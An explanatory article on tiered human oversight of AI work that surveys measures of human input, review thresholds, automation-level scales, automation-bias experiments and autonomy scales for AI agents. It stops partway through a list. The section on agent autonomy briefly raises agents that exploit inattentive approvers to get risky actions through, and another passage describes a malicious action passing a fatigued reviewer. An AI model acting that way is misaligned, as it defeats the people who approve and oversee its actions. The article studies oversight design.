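# Tiered human oversight of AI work

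## What grading human oversight means and how human input is measured

Under tiered human oversight, some of the work done by artificial intelligence (AI) systems gets more human attention than the rest. A tier is a class of AI work that receives a set amount and kind of human input. A piece of work's tier may depend on the harm an error would do, the system's uncertainty about its answer, or the system's track record on similar tasks. For example, a bank might let software close routine alerts, send doubtful ones to an analyst, and require two signatures before anyone freezes a customer's account.

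A firm can answer yes to the more familiar question about oversight, whether there is a "human in the loop", under almost any arrangement. A blog post by Prove AI, a software vendor, gives the example of a bank's queue of money-laundering alerts. An analyst may approve each alert before it closes, or the system may close most alerts itself and pass on only the exceptions. The system may also close all of them while a quality team spot-checks a sample, or while a manager signs off the whole batch at the end of the period. The post gives no figures for how many banks use each arrangement, but all four are called "human in the loop", so a reader who has only the label cannot tell whether people looked at every alert or at 4% of them. If somebody raises the level of risk at which alerts go to an analyst, people see fewer of them, but the written description of the control stays the same.

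### In, on and out of the loop

An arrangement is human-in-the-loop if nothing takes effect until a person acts. It is human-on-the-loop if the system acts by default but a person can stop or change what it does, and human-out-of-the-loop if no person reviews or can stop individual outputs. According to Prove AI, *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), a survey of 628 organisations by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, uses much the same categories and adds "human support", in which the AI recommends and a person acts.

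These terms fit a tier better than a whole system. The bank that reviews only exceptions, for example, has a review threshold, a risk or uncertainty score above which a case goes to a person. No single term describes its whole queue, because people are in the loop for cases above the threshold and out of the loop for the rest, unless someone is watching as those alerts are closed and can step in.

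Anderson and Fort (2022), in *Human Where?*, traced "human in the loop" to American military engineering of the 1950s, where engineers were trying to keep missile fire-control systems stable and precise. The engineers treated the human operator as a component, but an awkward one, because people adapt in ways that equations do not capture. Two of the engineers advised designing systems so that the operator had to do little more than a simple amplifier does. By the 1990s machine-learning researchers were using the phrase for people who train an algorithm. Anderson and Fort list about ten meanings, and official definitions have not resolved the ambiguity. In 2019 the European Commission's expert group on AI defined human-in-the-loop as the ability to intervene in every decision cycle, and its definition of human-on-the-loop covered the system's design as well as its monitoring.

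It is also often unclear whether the person is helping the AI or the AI is helping the person. In *Human-in-the-loop or AI-in-the-loop?*, Natarajan, Mathur and colleagues (2025) contrast two systems that people call human-in-the-loop. One is a video recommender that takes corrections from people but chooses what to show. The other is a program that warns a physician that a patient about to receive steroids has diabetes. The physician makes the decision, and the treatment would go ahead with or without the software. Natarajan and colleagues would keep the name "human-in-the-loop" for the recommender and call the clinical program "AI-in-the-loop".

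Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, classify arrangements by how the person can affect the result, using a route planner as an example. If the planner offers one route and the driver can only accept or reject it, they call this trivial monitoring, because the human can halt the process but can't influence the answer. If it offers several routes and the driver picks one, that is an endpoint action. If the driver says "I want to visit my sibling" and the planner asks when, with whom and with what luggage, and perhaps ends by suggesting the train, that is involved interaction. Chiodo and colleagues argue that involved interaction has the most potential for safety, since the person has more chances to notice a problem before the end. They base this on the theory of computation, not on experiments, and they acknowledge that the more often work passes back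 and forth, the harder it is to predict or explain the outcome. The classification is useful for tiered oversight because it shows that the *kind* of human input matters as well as the amount. Approving work before it can proceed is a different job from being able to stop it, even if both take an hour a day.

In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) argue against using the loop metaphor for deployed decision systems. They point out that a loop is a path that returns to where it began, as in a robot's control circuit, and a system that decides on loan applications has no such path. Their larger objection is that the phrase "human in the loop" lets a company advertise a human's involvement without disclosing when that human can intervene or whether the intervention has any effect. They are probably right about the metaphor, but regulators and firms are unlikely to stop using it.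 A more modest remedy is to ask for a numerical measure of human input whenever the phrase is used.

### Five measures of human input

The share of human input is how much of a piece of work people do or check. There are at least five ways to measure it.

Working time is the obvious measure of human input, but it misleads when nobody records the errors that get through. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) describes two hypothetical analysts who each receive an AI draft of a one-page brief that would take ninety minutes to write by hand. The first checks the draft against company filings, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in thirty-four minutes. The second reads it, likes it and finishes in six. Measured by time, human input was 38% of the original effort for the first analyst and 7% for the second, so the second looks more productive. But the second analyst also sent out two wrong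 figures, which somebody will have to spend time on later.

Review coverage is the fraction of outputs that a person looks at. It is easy to log and is what distinguishes the four kinds of alert queue, but it does not measure how carefully people look.

Content contributed is the number of words, lines of code or images that people made. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent (an AI system that takes actions with tools, such as running commands or sending messages). On average, each user prompt led to around ten actions and 2,400 words of output. A user who types a 25-word prompt therefore supplies about 1% of the text in an average exchange.

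Counting decisions gives very different results for the same sessions. Anthropic had a model read the transcripts, list the meaningful decisions and attribute each one to the user or to Claude. People made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what counts as finished, and about 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change. Merging the two into one percentage would be a mistake, because the result would depend mostly on how many small execution decisions the model listed.

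The last measure is interventions per task, or how often a person steps in. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that interventions per session among the company's own staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The higher success rate suggests that the fall was healthy, but people also step in less when they stop paying attention. Outside the company, new users let the agent run with no manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users with about 750 sessions of experience. Yet experienced users interrupted the agent in around 9% of turns, against 5% for newcomers. Whether oversight declines or grows with experience therefore depends on whether it is measured by approvals or interruptions. The same study reports that 73% of the actions agents took through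 Anthropic's developer interface appeared to have a human in the loop "in some way", which doesn't establish how much oversight that person exercised.

The measures can give very different results for the same work. Suppose an AI system writes 100 drafts, each of which would take an hour to write by hand. A person opens each one, spends ten seconds on it and approves it unchanged. The person has reviewed every draft, but has spent just under 17 minutes on what would have been 100 hours of work.

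| Measure | Human input for the 100 drafts |
|---|---|
| Working time | About 0.3% of the time the work would take by hand |
| Review coverage | 100% |
| Content contributed | 0% of the words |
| Decisions made | All 100 decisions to release, none about what the drafts contain |
| Interventions | 0 per draft |

A company could accurately describe the same AI workflow as full human review or as almost complete automation, depending on what it measures. Tiers of human involvement mean nothing until somebody names the measure, whether they are labelled "low", "medium" and "high" or given as percentages, as in some proposals for AI-led research.

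None of the five measures shows whether the checking works. That requires the catch rate, the fraction of wrong or harmful outputs that a reviewer detects and stops. It can't be calculated from ordinary logs, because an error the reviewer missed looks the same there as a correct output the reviewer passed. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends planting known-bad outputs in the approval stream and counting how many the reviewers stop. In *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, Lonkar (2026) proposes that firms record four review outcomes: the reviewer corrects a machine error, accepts one, changes a correct output, or passes an ambiguous case to someone else.

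Automation bias and habituation are the two standard reasons to expect a low catch rate from the person with the 100 drafts. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, and it can be present from the first draft. Habituation is the decline in scrutiny as a reviewer meets many similar, mostly harmless requests. Researchers have had a chance to measure habituation in users of coding agents. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests tracking how a reviewer's acceptance rate changes with fatigue. In the Cambridge survey, 55% of financial companies named loss of human oversight as a top risk, and the Centre warns that the volume of AI-written code is making manual review less and less effective.

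### When review pays

With a catch rate in hand it is possible to say which cases deserve a person's time. Let *p* be the chance that an output is wrong, *L* the loss if a wrong output goes through, *h* the catch rate and *c* the cost of one review. Releasing the output unchecked costs *p* × *L* on average. Sending it to a person costs *c* for certain, plus *p* × (1 − *h*) × *L* for the errors the reviewer misses. Review is the cheaper course when

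*p* × *h* × *L* > *c*.

Dividing through gives a review threshold of *c* / (*h* × *L*), and a case goes to a person when *p* is above it. Lonkar proposes an equivalent rule for software that reads invoices and bank statements.

Suppose an error costs 1,000 and a review costs 5, in the same currency. If the reviewer catches 80% of errors, review is worth its cost when the chance of error is above 5 / 800, or about 0.6%. If the reviewer catches only 10%, the threshold rises to 5 / 100, or 5%, so the weaker reviewer should see fewer cases. For example, releasing an output with a 3% chance of error unchecked loses 30 on average. The strong reviewer prevents 24 of that loss for a price of 5, while the weak one prevents 3 for the same price. The weak review costs more than it saves, and the money would be better spent on raising the catch rate or the quality of the drafts, but this does not make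 the output safe to release.

Risk tiers more or less follow from the formula. With the same strong reviewer and a loss of 100,000, the threshold drops to about one in 16,000, so in practice a person should review everything. With a loss of 5, the threshold exceeds 100%, so review is never worthwhile. The loss can differ even between two answers from the same system. In *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026) studied a program that predicts whether the Columbia River will be too warm for salmon on a given day. They set the cost of a missed warm day at 100, a false alarm at 3 and an expert review at 1. With a perfect reviewer, a prediction of "safe" should go to the expert if its chance of being wrong exceeds 1%, and a prediction of "too warm" should go if that chance exceeds 33%.

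The rule descends from the reject option, which *Answer or Abstain* (2026) dates to papers by Chow in 1957 and 1970. Chow let a pattern-recognition machine decline to answer, and worked out when it should in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives a simple case with two possible labels, in which a machine that can decline at 0.2 of the cost of an error should answer only when it is more than 80% sure of one label. Chow's rule assigns a fixed cost to a rejection and doesn't specify what happens to the case next. If a faultless reviewer takes the case, *h* is 1 and the threshold is *c* / *L*. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) applies this version to AI answers, where a 30% chance of a fault makes review worthwhile if it costs 20% of the loss it prevents, but not if it costs 40%.

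All of this assumes that *p* is known. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) objects that Chow's rule requires exact probabilities, which nobody has in practice. The salmon study supports this objection. Yu and colleagues built a risk estimator that ranked days from safest to riskiest slightly better than the program's own confidence did. With the thresholds above, it still cost more than Chow's rule, 0.567 a day against 0.416, and sent more days to the expert. Applying a 1% threshold requires distinguishing a 0.5% risk from a 2% risk, and the estimator had few errors to learn that from. Track records present the same difficulty. To be 95% confident that a system errs less than 0.6% of the time, an organisation needs nearly 500 audited outputs without an error. Lijo's example, with a threshold of 0.85%, requires 352.

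Underestimating how often an AI makes mistakes can lead a reviewer to check too little. Lijo ran an experiment in which an AI reviewer checked AI-written briefs, each containing nine figures. When told that the drafting model erred one-tenth as often as it really did, the reviewer checked seven fewer figures per brief than when told the true rate, and it let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs instead of none. The reviewer was a model with explicit instructions about costs, so the result is at best suggestive about people.

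The rule also leaves out the errors that reviewers introduce. Suppose a reviewer spoils one in every hundred correct outputs, at the same loss of 1,000 each. The threshold for the strong reviewer above then roughly triples, from 0.6% to about 1.9%. Yu and colleagues give a more general test for a reviewer whose decision replaces the machine's: review raises accuracy only if the reviewer is right more often than the machine *on the cases that the reviewer receives*. On the river data, they put the break-even point at about 93%, which is a demanding standard.

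Delay also matters, and it can rise even when the average time per task falls. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, model a team whose tasks wait in a queue. In their simulation, a task takes an hour by hand. With AI it takes half an hour of review, but errors escape in 15% of cases and come back as long repairs, which brings the average to 0.85 hours per task. Tasks still wait longer in the queue with AI, because an occasional long repair holds up everything behind it. AI shortens the wait only when the manual team would be busy more than about 76% of the time.

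The most serious omission is that *h* and *c* vary with workload. When a queue builds up, each minute of review delays more work, so the cost of a review rises and the threshold rises with it. Bartolucci and Vivo calculated what a perfectly rational reviewer would do as risky drafts became more common. The threshold rose from about 11% to 33%, so the reviewer began to pass drafts with a 30% chance of error without review just when there were more of them. Fatigue lowers the catch rate. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares two hypothetical systems that screen an agent's actions, one of which refers five actions a day to its human reviewer and the other five hundred. The first reviewer reads every request, while the second is clicking "approve" out of habit by the three-hundredth harmless one and lets through a malicious action late in the stream.

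The arithmetic in that thought experiment is sound. An organisation that lowers its threshold as a precaution sends more cases to the same people. If their catch rate drops from 80% to 10% as a result, the sensible threshold rises from 0.6% to 5%, and most of the extra reviews are wasted. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates error-checking in the main US food-aid programme. When reviewers looked only at cases that AI had flagged, 17 jurisdictions reached the study's target if the reviewers fixed 60% of the real errors in those cases, and 21 did if they fixed them all. Adding ordinary review of unflagged cases raised those numbers to 24 and 27.

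A threshold therefore also needs a workload limit. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* proposes a maximum sustainable load for each reviewer in each risk tier. When requests exceed that load, the organisation has to slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or find more reviewers.

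## The ten-level automation scale and what experiments found about it

A review threshold determines which cases go to a person, but not how the person and the machine divide the work on each one. The best-known way to describe that division is the ten-level scale in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) report on remote-controlled underwater vehicles. The scale runs from a person working without help to a computer that acts and ignores the person.

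Since 1951, engineers had had lists of what people do better, such as exercising judgement, and what machines do better, such as reacting quickly. They had also often thought of a system as either automated or not. According to O'Reilly's *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, Sheridan and Verplank proposed the scale to counter that view. They never intended it to guide designers, although critics later faulted it for offering no guidance.

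Underwater work did not fit well with the view that a task is either manual or automated. In one MIT system, an operator guided a mechanical arm to a nut and recorded the position. The computer then unscrewed the nut, tugging after each turn to test whether it had come free. The operator could take over at any time by pulling the control stick.

### The ten levels

The textbook chapter *Automation* (Hornbæk, Kristensson and Oulasvirta, 2025) gives the scale in the form that most later researchers use. The right-hand column shows an invented example in which an underwater vehicle has to get around a wreck.

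| Level | What the computer does | Getting around the wreck |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | The pilot reads the sonar and steers |
| 2 | Lists all the options | It plots every passable route |
| 3 | Narrows the options | It shows the three best routes |
| 4 | Suggests one option | It recommends a route, which the pilot may ignore |
| 5 | Acts if the person approves | It waits for the pilot to press "go" |
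| 6 | Acts unless the person vetoes in time | It sets off after 30 seconds unless the pilot stops it |
| 7 | Acts, then tells the person | It sets off and reports its route |
| 8 | Acts, and tells the person if asked | The pilot has to request the route |
| 9 | Acts, and tells the person if it decides to | It reports only the detours it classes as important |
| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the person | The pilot gets no report and has no say |

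The first four levels differ in how far the computer shapes the choice, but the person still has to act. At level 3, for instance, the pilot may never learn that a fourth route existed. Baum and Laux (2026) point out in *Constitutive vs. Corrective* that the step from level 5 to level 6 is a change in kind, because it turns a human-in-the-loop arrangement into a human-on-the-loop one. Levels 7 to 9 differ only in what the person is told afterwards.

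A single number therefore combines how many options the person sees, who has to act before anything happens, and how much the person finds out. It doesn't measure effort, so a ten-second approval and one that follows an hour of editing both count as level 5.

### From one ladder to four

In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens proposed grading four functions separately. The functions follow a simple model of how people handle information, in which they sense something, interpret it, decide what to do and respond. Hornbæk and colleagues give examples of each:

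- **Acquiring information.** A system might turn a radar sensor to follow a target, or sort incoming items by priority.
- **Analysing information.** It might project a trend in a factory's output, or combine several readings into one display.
- **Selecting a decision.** It might pick a route around bad weather. Unlike analysis, this requires some assumption about what each outcome is worth.
- **Carrying out the action.** It might do the physical work that a person would otherwise do by hand.

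A system can have a high level of automation for one function and a low level for another. The table shows this for a hypothetical hospital system that monitors for dangerous infections. The scale's ten descriptions fit decisions best because they are about options and approvals, so the table grades the other functions only as high or low.

| Function | What happens | Degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
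| Acquiring information | Sensors record every patient's pulse, temperature and blood pressure | High |
| Analysing information | Software combines the readings into a risk score and flags some patients | High |
| Selecting a decision | Software recommends one drug and dose, and a doctor decides | Level 4 |
| Carrying out the action | A nurse sets up the drip by hand | Low |

If the hospital buys a pump that starts the drip as soon as the doctor approves, only the last row changes. On the original scale, the whole system would move from level 4 to level 5, and the level number would not describe the sensors or the risk score.

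A rule that "a doctor decides" covers only the third row. The doctor can reject a bad recommendation, but has little chance of helping a patient the software failed to flag. To catch those patients, a hospital would have to add human input to the first two rows, for example by having nurses examine some patients with low scores.

Parasuraman and colleagues offered their framework as a design aid. A designer first asks how a proposed level on each scale would affect the performance of the people involved, then considers how reliable the automation is and how serious the consequences of its mistakes would be. The effect on people's performance turned out to be hard to predict.

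### The jobs automation leaves to people

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explains why people tend to do badly at the work that remains after automation. It deals mainly with industrial plants where a computer handles normal running and an operator steps in when something goes wrong. A designer who thinks operators are unreliable will automate as much as possible, which leaves the operator with whatever the designer couldn't work out how to automate. Those tasks may be an odd assortment, with little support for any of them.

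One of those tasks is to take over in an emergency. An experienced operator can move a process to a new setting smoothly and with few adjustments, while a beginner repeatedly overshoots and corrects. The skill fades without practice, so an expert who has spent years watching a computer may control the process like a beginner. An operator also usually has to take over when the process is already misbehaving, which calls for more skill than normal.

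An operator who suddenly takes over from a computer also lacks an up-to-date picture of the plant, because there is no time to build one. Bainbridge notes that people who ran plants by hand would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing.

The other main task is to watch the computer and notice when it fails. Bainbridge cites laboratory studies from around 1950, which found that even highly motivated people cannot sustain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Having them keep a log doesn't solve this, since people can write down numbers without taking them in. If the computer does the job because it decides better or faster than the operator, the operator can't check each decision in real time and can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

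Bainbridge's remedies all have drawbacks. Operators could run the plant by hand for a short part of each shift, or practise on simulators, although simulators can't reproduce unforeseen faults. Engineers could make systems fail in obvious ways, because automatic control can hide a growing fault by compensating for it until it is too large to control. Failures that develop within seconds need an automatic response, and Bainbridge argues against building the plant if a reliable one is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable. Operators would stop trusting a computer that was made to fail more often to keep them alert. Bainbridge mentions an experiment in which a computer aid made performance worse because the operators still made every decision themselves and also had to check the computer.

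The more reliable the automation is, the less practice its operators get, and the more an organisation may need to spend on training them. Bainbridge reached this conclusion by reasoning from earlier studies and from experience in plants, and the paper contains no new experiment.

### Students with and without an automated aid

In the 1990s the psychologists Linda Skitka and Kathleen Mosier, with Mark Burdick of NASA, tested one part of this argument by examining whether people monitor less carefully when a machine is monitoring too. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes how 80 students flew eight short flights on a desktop simulator. Each student kept a symbol on a moving target with a joystick, pressed a button whenever the aircraft passed a marker on a map, and pressed others when gauges strayed into a red zone. There were 100 such events in all.

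Half the students also had an automated aid that announced events and recommended what to do. The researchers told them that the aid could be wrong, but that the gauges and map were always right. The aid failed to announce six events, and six other times it gave an instruction that contradicted the instruments.

| Average per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Missed, of the 6 events the aid did not announce | 2.44 (41%) | 0.18 (3%) |
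| Correct, of the 88 events the aid handled properly | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Correct, of all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

The students with the aid missed far more of the six unannounced events. They also followed 3.92 of the six false instructions, which means that their catch rate was about 35%, even though they had perfectly accurate instruments on the same screen. Nearly a quarter of them followed all six. (The 3% for the unaided group is slightly flattering, because the researchers counted any button press as noticing an event, even if it was the wrong button.)

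The last row of the table shows that the aided group did better overall, though people who cite this experiment often leave this out. With the aid, students gave about 11 more correct responses on the 88 events it handled properly and about 6 fewer on the 12 it got wrong. At those rates, it would stop being useful once it was wrong on roughly one event in five. But this treats all mistakes as equally bad. If a mistake on one of the 12 events were about twice as bad as a mistake on an ordinary one, the aid would do more harm than good even at its actual reliability. A machine may well fail on unusual cases, where mistakes can be more serious.

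Too much faith in the aid doesn't adequately explain the errors. The students believed it announced about 81% of events, when it actually announced 94%. They overestimated how much it missed and still didn't look for themselves. Those who reported that the aid let them hand over responsibility made more errors of both kinds.

Skitka's team tried to reduce these errors in a second experiment with 144 students. Some worked alone and others in pairs, with a "co-pilot" who shared the monitoring and also had arithmetic problems to do. The pairs missed as many unannounced events as the people working alone, and followed as many false instructions. Showing the word "Verify" beside each instruction made no difference either. Students taught about these particular errors followed an average of 2.59 of the six false instructions, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training, but they were no better at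 catching events that the aid failed to announce. Adding a second reviewer to a high-risk tier may therefore not make it safer, though pairs who check independently might do better than pairs sharing a screen.

Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes related trials with professional pilots instead of students with a few minutes' training. The pilots flew a simulated trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco, during which the aircraft's warning system gave a false alarm of an engine fire. Virtually all of them shut down the engine, although the researchers had reminded them beforehand that five other indicators of a fire were available. Afterwards, the same pilots wrote in a questionnaire that the warning message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

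### Pooling the experiments

Experiments like Skitka's compare an aid with no aid. To learn whether *more* automation does more harm, researchers have to compare several degrees of it. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) reports one such experiment. Some researchers hoped the middle of the scale would work best because it keeps the operator involved, but individual experiments gave conflicting results, and most were small.

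In 2014 Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and colleagues pooled 18 experiments. Within each experiment they ranked the conditions from least to most automated, counting automation as greater if it reached a higher level or a later one of the four functions. They then calculated the correlation between that ranking and the ranking of the results. A correlation of +1 means the result rose with every step up in automation, −1 means it fell with every step, and 0 means there was no consistent pattern.

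On average, as automation increased, performance rose in normal running (+0.51) but fell when the automation broke down and people had to do the task by hand (−0.34). Situation awareness, a person's grasp of what the system is doing and is likely to do next, also fell (−0.29). Workload fell too, but less consistently. The researchers called this pattern the lumberjack effect, after the saying about trees, "the higher they are, the farther they fall." The evidence for the benefit was much stronger than the evidence for the harm (one-sided p-values of 0.0005 and 0.03).

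The harm was most likely to appear when automation moved from analysing information to selecting an action, which supports having four ladders. The finding suggests that designers can automate the gathering and analysis of information fairly freely, but should be more careful about letting the machine recommend what to do. It also suggests that level 4 is riskier than it sounds, because the person officially makes the decision but no longer has to work out what to do.

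In the pooled measure, failure meant that the automation stopped working and everybody knew it. That definition doesn't cover an AI system that drafts a report with a wrong figure, because the system is still working and the reviewer gets no signal to take over. Such an error is closer to the false instructions in Skitka's simulator.

### Does the trade-off hold for experts?

Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, doubt that we can learn much about complex work from the pattern, because only four of the 18 experiments used anyone other than students. They compare those four with their own early results from licensed nuclear operators, who worked in a full-scale simulator with four different degrees of automation in their procedures.

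| Participants | Normal performance | Performance after a failure | Situation awareness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military staff outside their own specialty | −0.82 | Not measured | 0 |
| Military staff with some relevant expertise | 0 | Not measured | 0 |
| Air traffic controllers | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Airline pilots | +1 | Not measured | Not measured |
| Licensed nuclear operators | 0 | Not measured | +1 |

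The five experiments showed no sign of the lumberjack effect. More automation improved normal performance in only one of them, and it didn't reduce situation awareness in any of the four that measured it. Among the nuclear operators, awareness rose with automation, and the effect was large. Jamieson and Skraaning conclude that the pooled result may hold for simple tasks that students can learn in a few hours, but that engineers have little reason to rely on it for a control room.

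The table does not establish that the trade-off disappears among experts. The trade-off is largely about what happens when automation fails, and only one of the five experiments, the one with air traffic controllers, measured that. The nuclear experiment, the most realistic of the five, did not. The zeros are also ambiguous. The ranking method counts two conditions as equal unless the difference between them is statistically significant, so an experiment with too few participants can produce a zero even if automation had a real effect. Experts are also evidently vulnerable to some kinds of automation failure, given how many pilots shut down a healthy engine.

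Jamieson and Skraaning were responding to David Kaber, who had helped develop the levels. Kaber accepted that the levels predicted human performance poorly but wanted to refine them, partly because designers had nothing better. Jamieson and Skraaning replied that after 65 years of imprecise predictions, dating from the lists of 1951, the concepts were probably at fault, and that lacking a replacement was no reason to keep a model that didn't work. Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, defended the trade-off model against Kaber, arguing that simplifying it in some respects and elaborating it in others would answer some of his criticisms.

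Eight years later, Johnson (2025) still described the trade-off as clear, citing the 2014 analysis. Calling it plausible, and shown mostly in students, would be more accurate. An experiment could settle the matter by giving licensed operators several degrees of automation in a realistic simulator and then making the automation fail.

### Objections to a single ladder

Jamieson and Skraaning quote a 2013 report for the US aviation regulator, which found that several airlines had written rigid levels of automation into their policies for pilots. But pilots can switch the autopilot, the automatic throttle and the flight computer on and off separately, and the combinations can't be ranked in a single order from least to most automated. The airlines rewrote their policies so that pilots could choose whatever combination suited the situation. At a 2014 workshop on automated oil drilling, a speaker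 asked whether anyone present found the levels useful, and nobody said yes.

Levels of automation also don't address some questions that designers have to answer. Jamieson and Skraaning wanted to know whether operators of a highly automated nuclear plant should deal with many separate automatic controllers or with one that represents them all, and whether one crew member should handle that communication or the whole crew should hear it. They found no useful guidance in the research on levels.

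The best-known scale in public use is SAE J3016, a standard for driving automation from the engineering body SAE International. It has six levels:

- At level 0 the driver does all the driving, although the car may give warnings or brake in an emergency.
- At level 1 the car controls either its steering or its speed.
- At level 2 it controls both, and the driver has to watch the road throughout.
- At level 3 the car drives itself in certain conditions, and the driver has to take over when it asks.
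- At level 4 it needs no one to take over, but still works only in certain conditions.
- At level 5 it can drive wherever a person could.

The standard sorts driving features by who does which part of the driving, though people often take a level 4 car to be better or more advanced than a level 2 car. A shuttle that drives slowly around one business park with nobody at the wheel is at level 4, while a car that can steer itself on any motorway in the country, with the driver watching, is at level 2. The level doesn't show which is safer or harder to build. Jamieson and Skraaning add that the 2016 edition leaves out automatic emergency braking and lane-keeping assistance, although both take over part of the driving, and they wonder how well such a simplified scale can serve designers or regulators.

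The driver's job also changes unevenly between levels. *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* (2014), a review of earlier studies, compared cars that control only their speed with cars that do nearly all the driving. With speed control alone, drivers still have to attend to the road. In a highly automated car they can turn to something else, but their situation awareness suffers if they do. The evidence is less consistent for partial automation, which falls between the two. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, note that some studies found that it puts an unsuitable mental load on drivers, while others found about the same load as in ordinary driving.

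Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist, has a more basic objection. A single scale implies that anyone who wants more automation has to accept less human control. He treats the two as separate dimensions and argues that good design can provide a lot of both. A phone camera, for example, sets the focus and exposure automatically, but the user still decides what to photograph, when to press the button and whether to keep the result.

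Shneiderman had long defended human control. Hornbæk and colleagues recount his 1997 debate with Pattie Maes, who was developing software agents that learn a user's habits and act without being asked. Shneiderman preferred tools that people operate directly, because users can predict what these tools will do and feel in charge of them. By the end of the debate, both agreed that people should also be able to operate their agents directly.

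Shneiderman is right that a single ladder makes the conflict between automation and human control look unavoidable. But the camera combines the two by dividing the job. The phone has nearly full authority over focus and the user has nearly full authority over the subject, so a separate ladder for each part would describe the camera equally well. The conflict can return within one part. If an aircraft has a second to avoid hitting the ground, either the pilot or the computer will pull up, and a design that waits for the pilot's approval may wait too long. The pilot can still decide beforehand when the computer may take over, but this only gives the pilot control over the rule, not the particular manoeuvre.

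## Scales of control for AI agents and AI-assisted jobs

Within one task, a software agent may read a complaint, decide who is at fault, write an apology and pay out money, whereas an aircraft's computer may take over a single manoeuvre. Since 2025 several groups have proposed scales of control for such agents and for the jobs they affect. These scales grade different things, including the user's role, how much the work needs people, and the risk of each action.

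Suppose an online shop has an agent that can answer customers' messages, look up orders and send refunds to their cards. A customer writes that a $90 coffee grinder arrived broken and asks for a refund.

### Five roles for the user

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without the user's involvement. They treat it as a choice developers make separately from the agent's capabilities, so even a very capable agent has little autonomy if it has to consult someone before every step. Each of their five levels is a role for the user, here an employee of the shop.

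| Level | User's role | How the shop handles the complaint | What the employee can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The employee decides what to do and has the agent find the order or draft a reply | Everything; the agent acts only when told to |
| 2 | Collaborator | The agent checks the order while the employee questions the courier | Edit the plan, divide the work, take over the agent's part at any time |
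| 3 | Consultant | The agent runs the case and asks whether the shop would prefer a refund or a replacement | Comment, pause the agent, ask for changes, but perhaps not take over |
| 4 | Approver | The agent settles on a refund and asks for a yes or no | Choose beforehand which actions need approval, approve or reject them, supply passwords |
| 5 | Observer | The agent pays and records the payment in a log | Read the log or shut the agent down |

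An agent asks a consultant and an approver different kinds of questions. In an example from Feng and colleagues, an agent writing a report might ask a consultant what the report should be like, but would ask an approver only to confirm a format it had already chosen. The approver's question takes less effort to answer and is easier to answer badly. Answering it is close to what Chiodo and colleagues call trivial monitoring, in which a person can stop a result but not shape it.

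Feng and colleagues recommend the operator role for high-stakes expert work, and the approver role for tasks with many small decisions where a mistake does little harm. They see few good reasons to make the user a mere observer. One is that the agent works in a closed environment, where its actions can't affect the outside world. Another is evidence that people's interventions make the results worse.

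Most refunds would suit an approver by this reasoning, but Feng and colleagues leave open how to stop approvers from rubber-stamping, how to detect an agent that exploits an inattentive approver to get risky actions through, and how an agent can reliably tell which actions are consequential. A rule can catch large refunds by their dollar amount, but a reply promising to pay for a damaged kitchen worktop has no amount to check, even though the promise could cost far more than the grinder.

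Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever makes the initial request. This causes a problem in the refund example, where the user is the customer and, as approver, would sign off their own refund. Anyone who assigns a level to such an agent therefore has to state whose involvement the level measures. The user can also be another AI agent, so a level 4 agent may get all its approvals from software, and its level doesn't establish that any person took part.

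*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) applies the five levels to 30 agents already in use, based on public documents and demos rather than tests of how the agents behaved. It puts agents that work in a web browser at levels 4 and 5. On platforms where businesses build their own agents, such as one to handle a shop's refunds, people design an agent at levels 1 and 2 but often run it at levels 3 to 5, where an incoming email can trigger it with nobody watching. On one such platform, HubSpot Breeze, actions need approval by default, but agents that start automatically can run without it. A shop could therefore move from level 4 to level 5 by changing its settings, so the level can't be identified from the product's name.

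The compilers also found no documented way to stop four of the 30 agents, including Breeze. Feng and colleagues give even the observer an emergency off-switch, so an agent that really had none would be above the top level of their scale.

Feng and colleagues propose a test that an outside body could use to certify the highest level at which an agent may operate. Testers first run the agent on a set of tasks with no help, then add human involvement round by round until it reaches a chosen success rate. The least involvement it needs to reach that rate determines its level. The test fits poorly with the idea that autonomy is a design choice. Suppose two refund agents never consult anyone, but one often pays the wrong customer. The less accurate agent would fail the first round and receive a lower level of autonomy, although it acts just as freely as the other.

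### How much the work needs people

The Human Agency Scale grades tasks instead of agents. Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025), in *Future of Work with AI Agents*, devised it to describe how much a person has to contribute for a task to go well. Its numbers run in the opposite direction from those of Feng and colleagues:

- H1: the AI agent handles the task entirely on its own.
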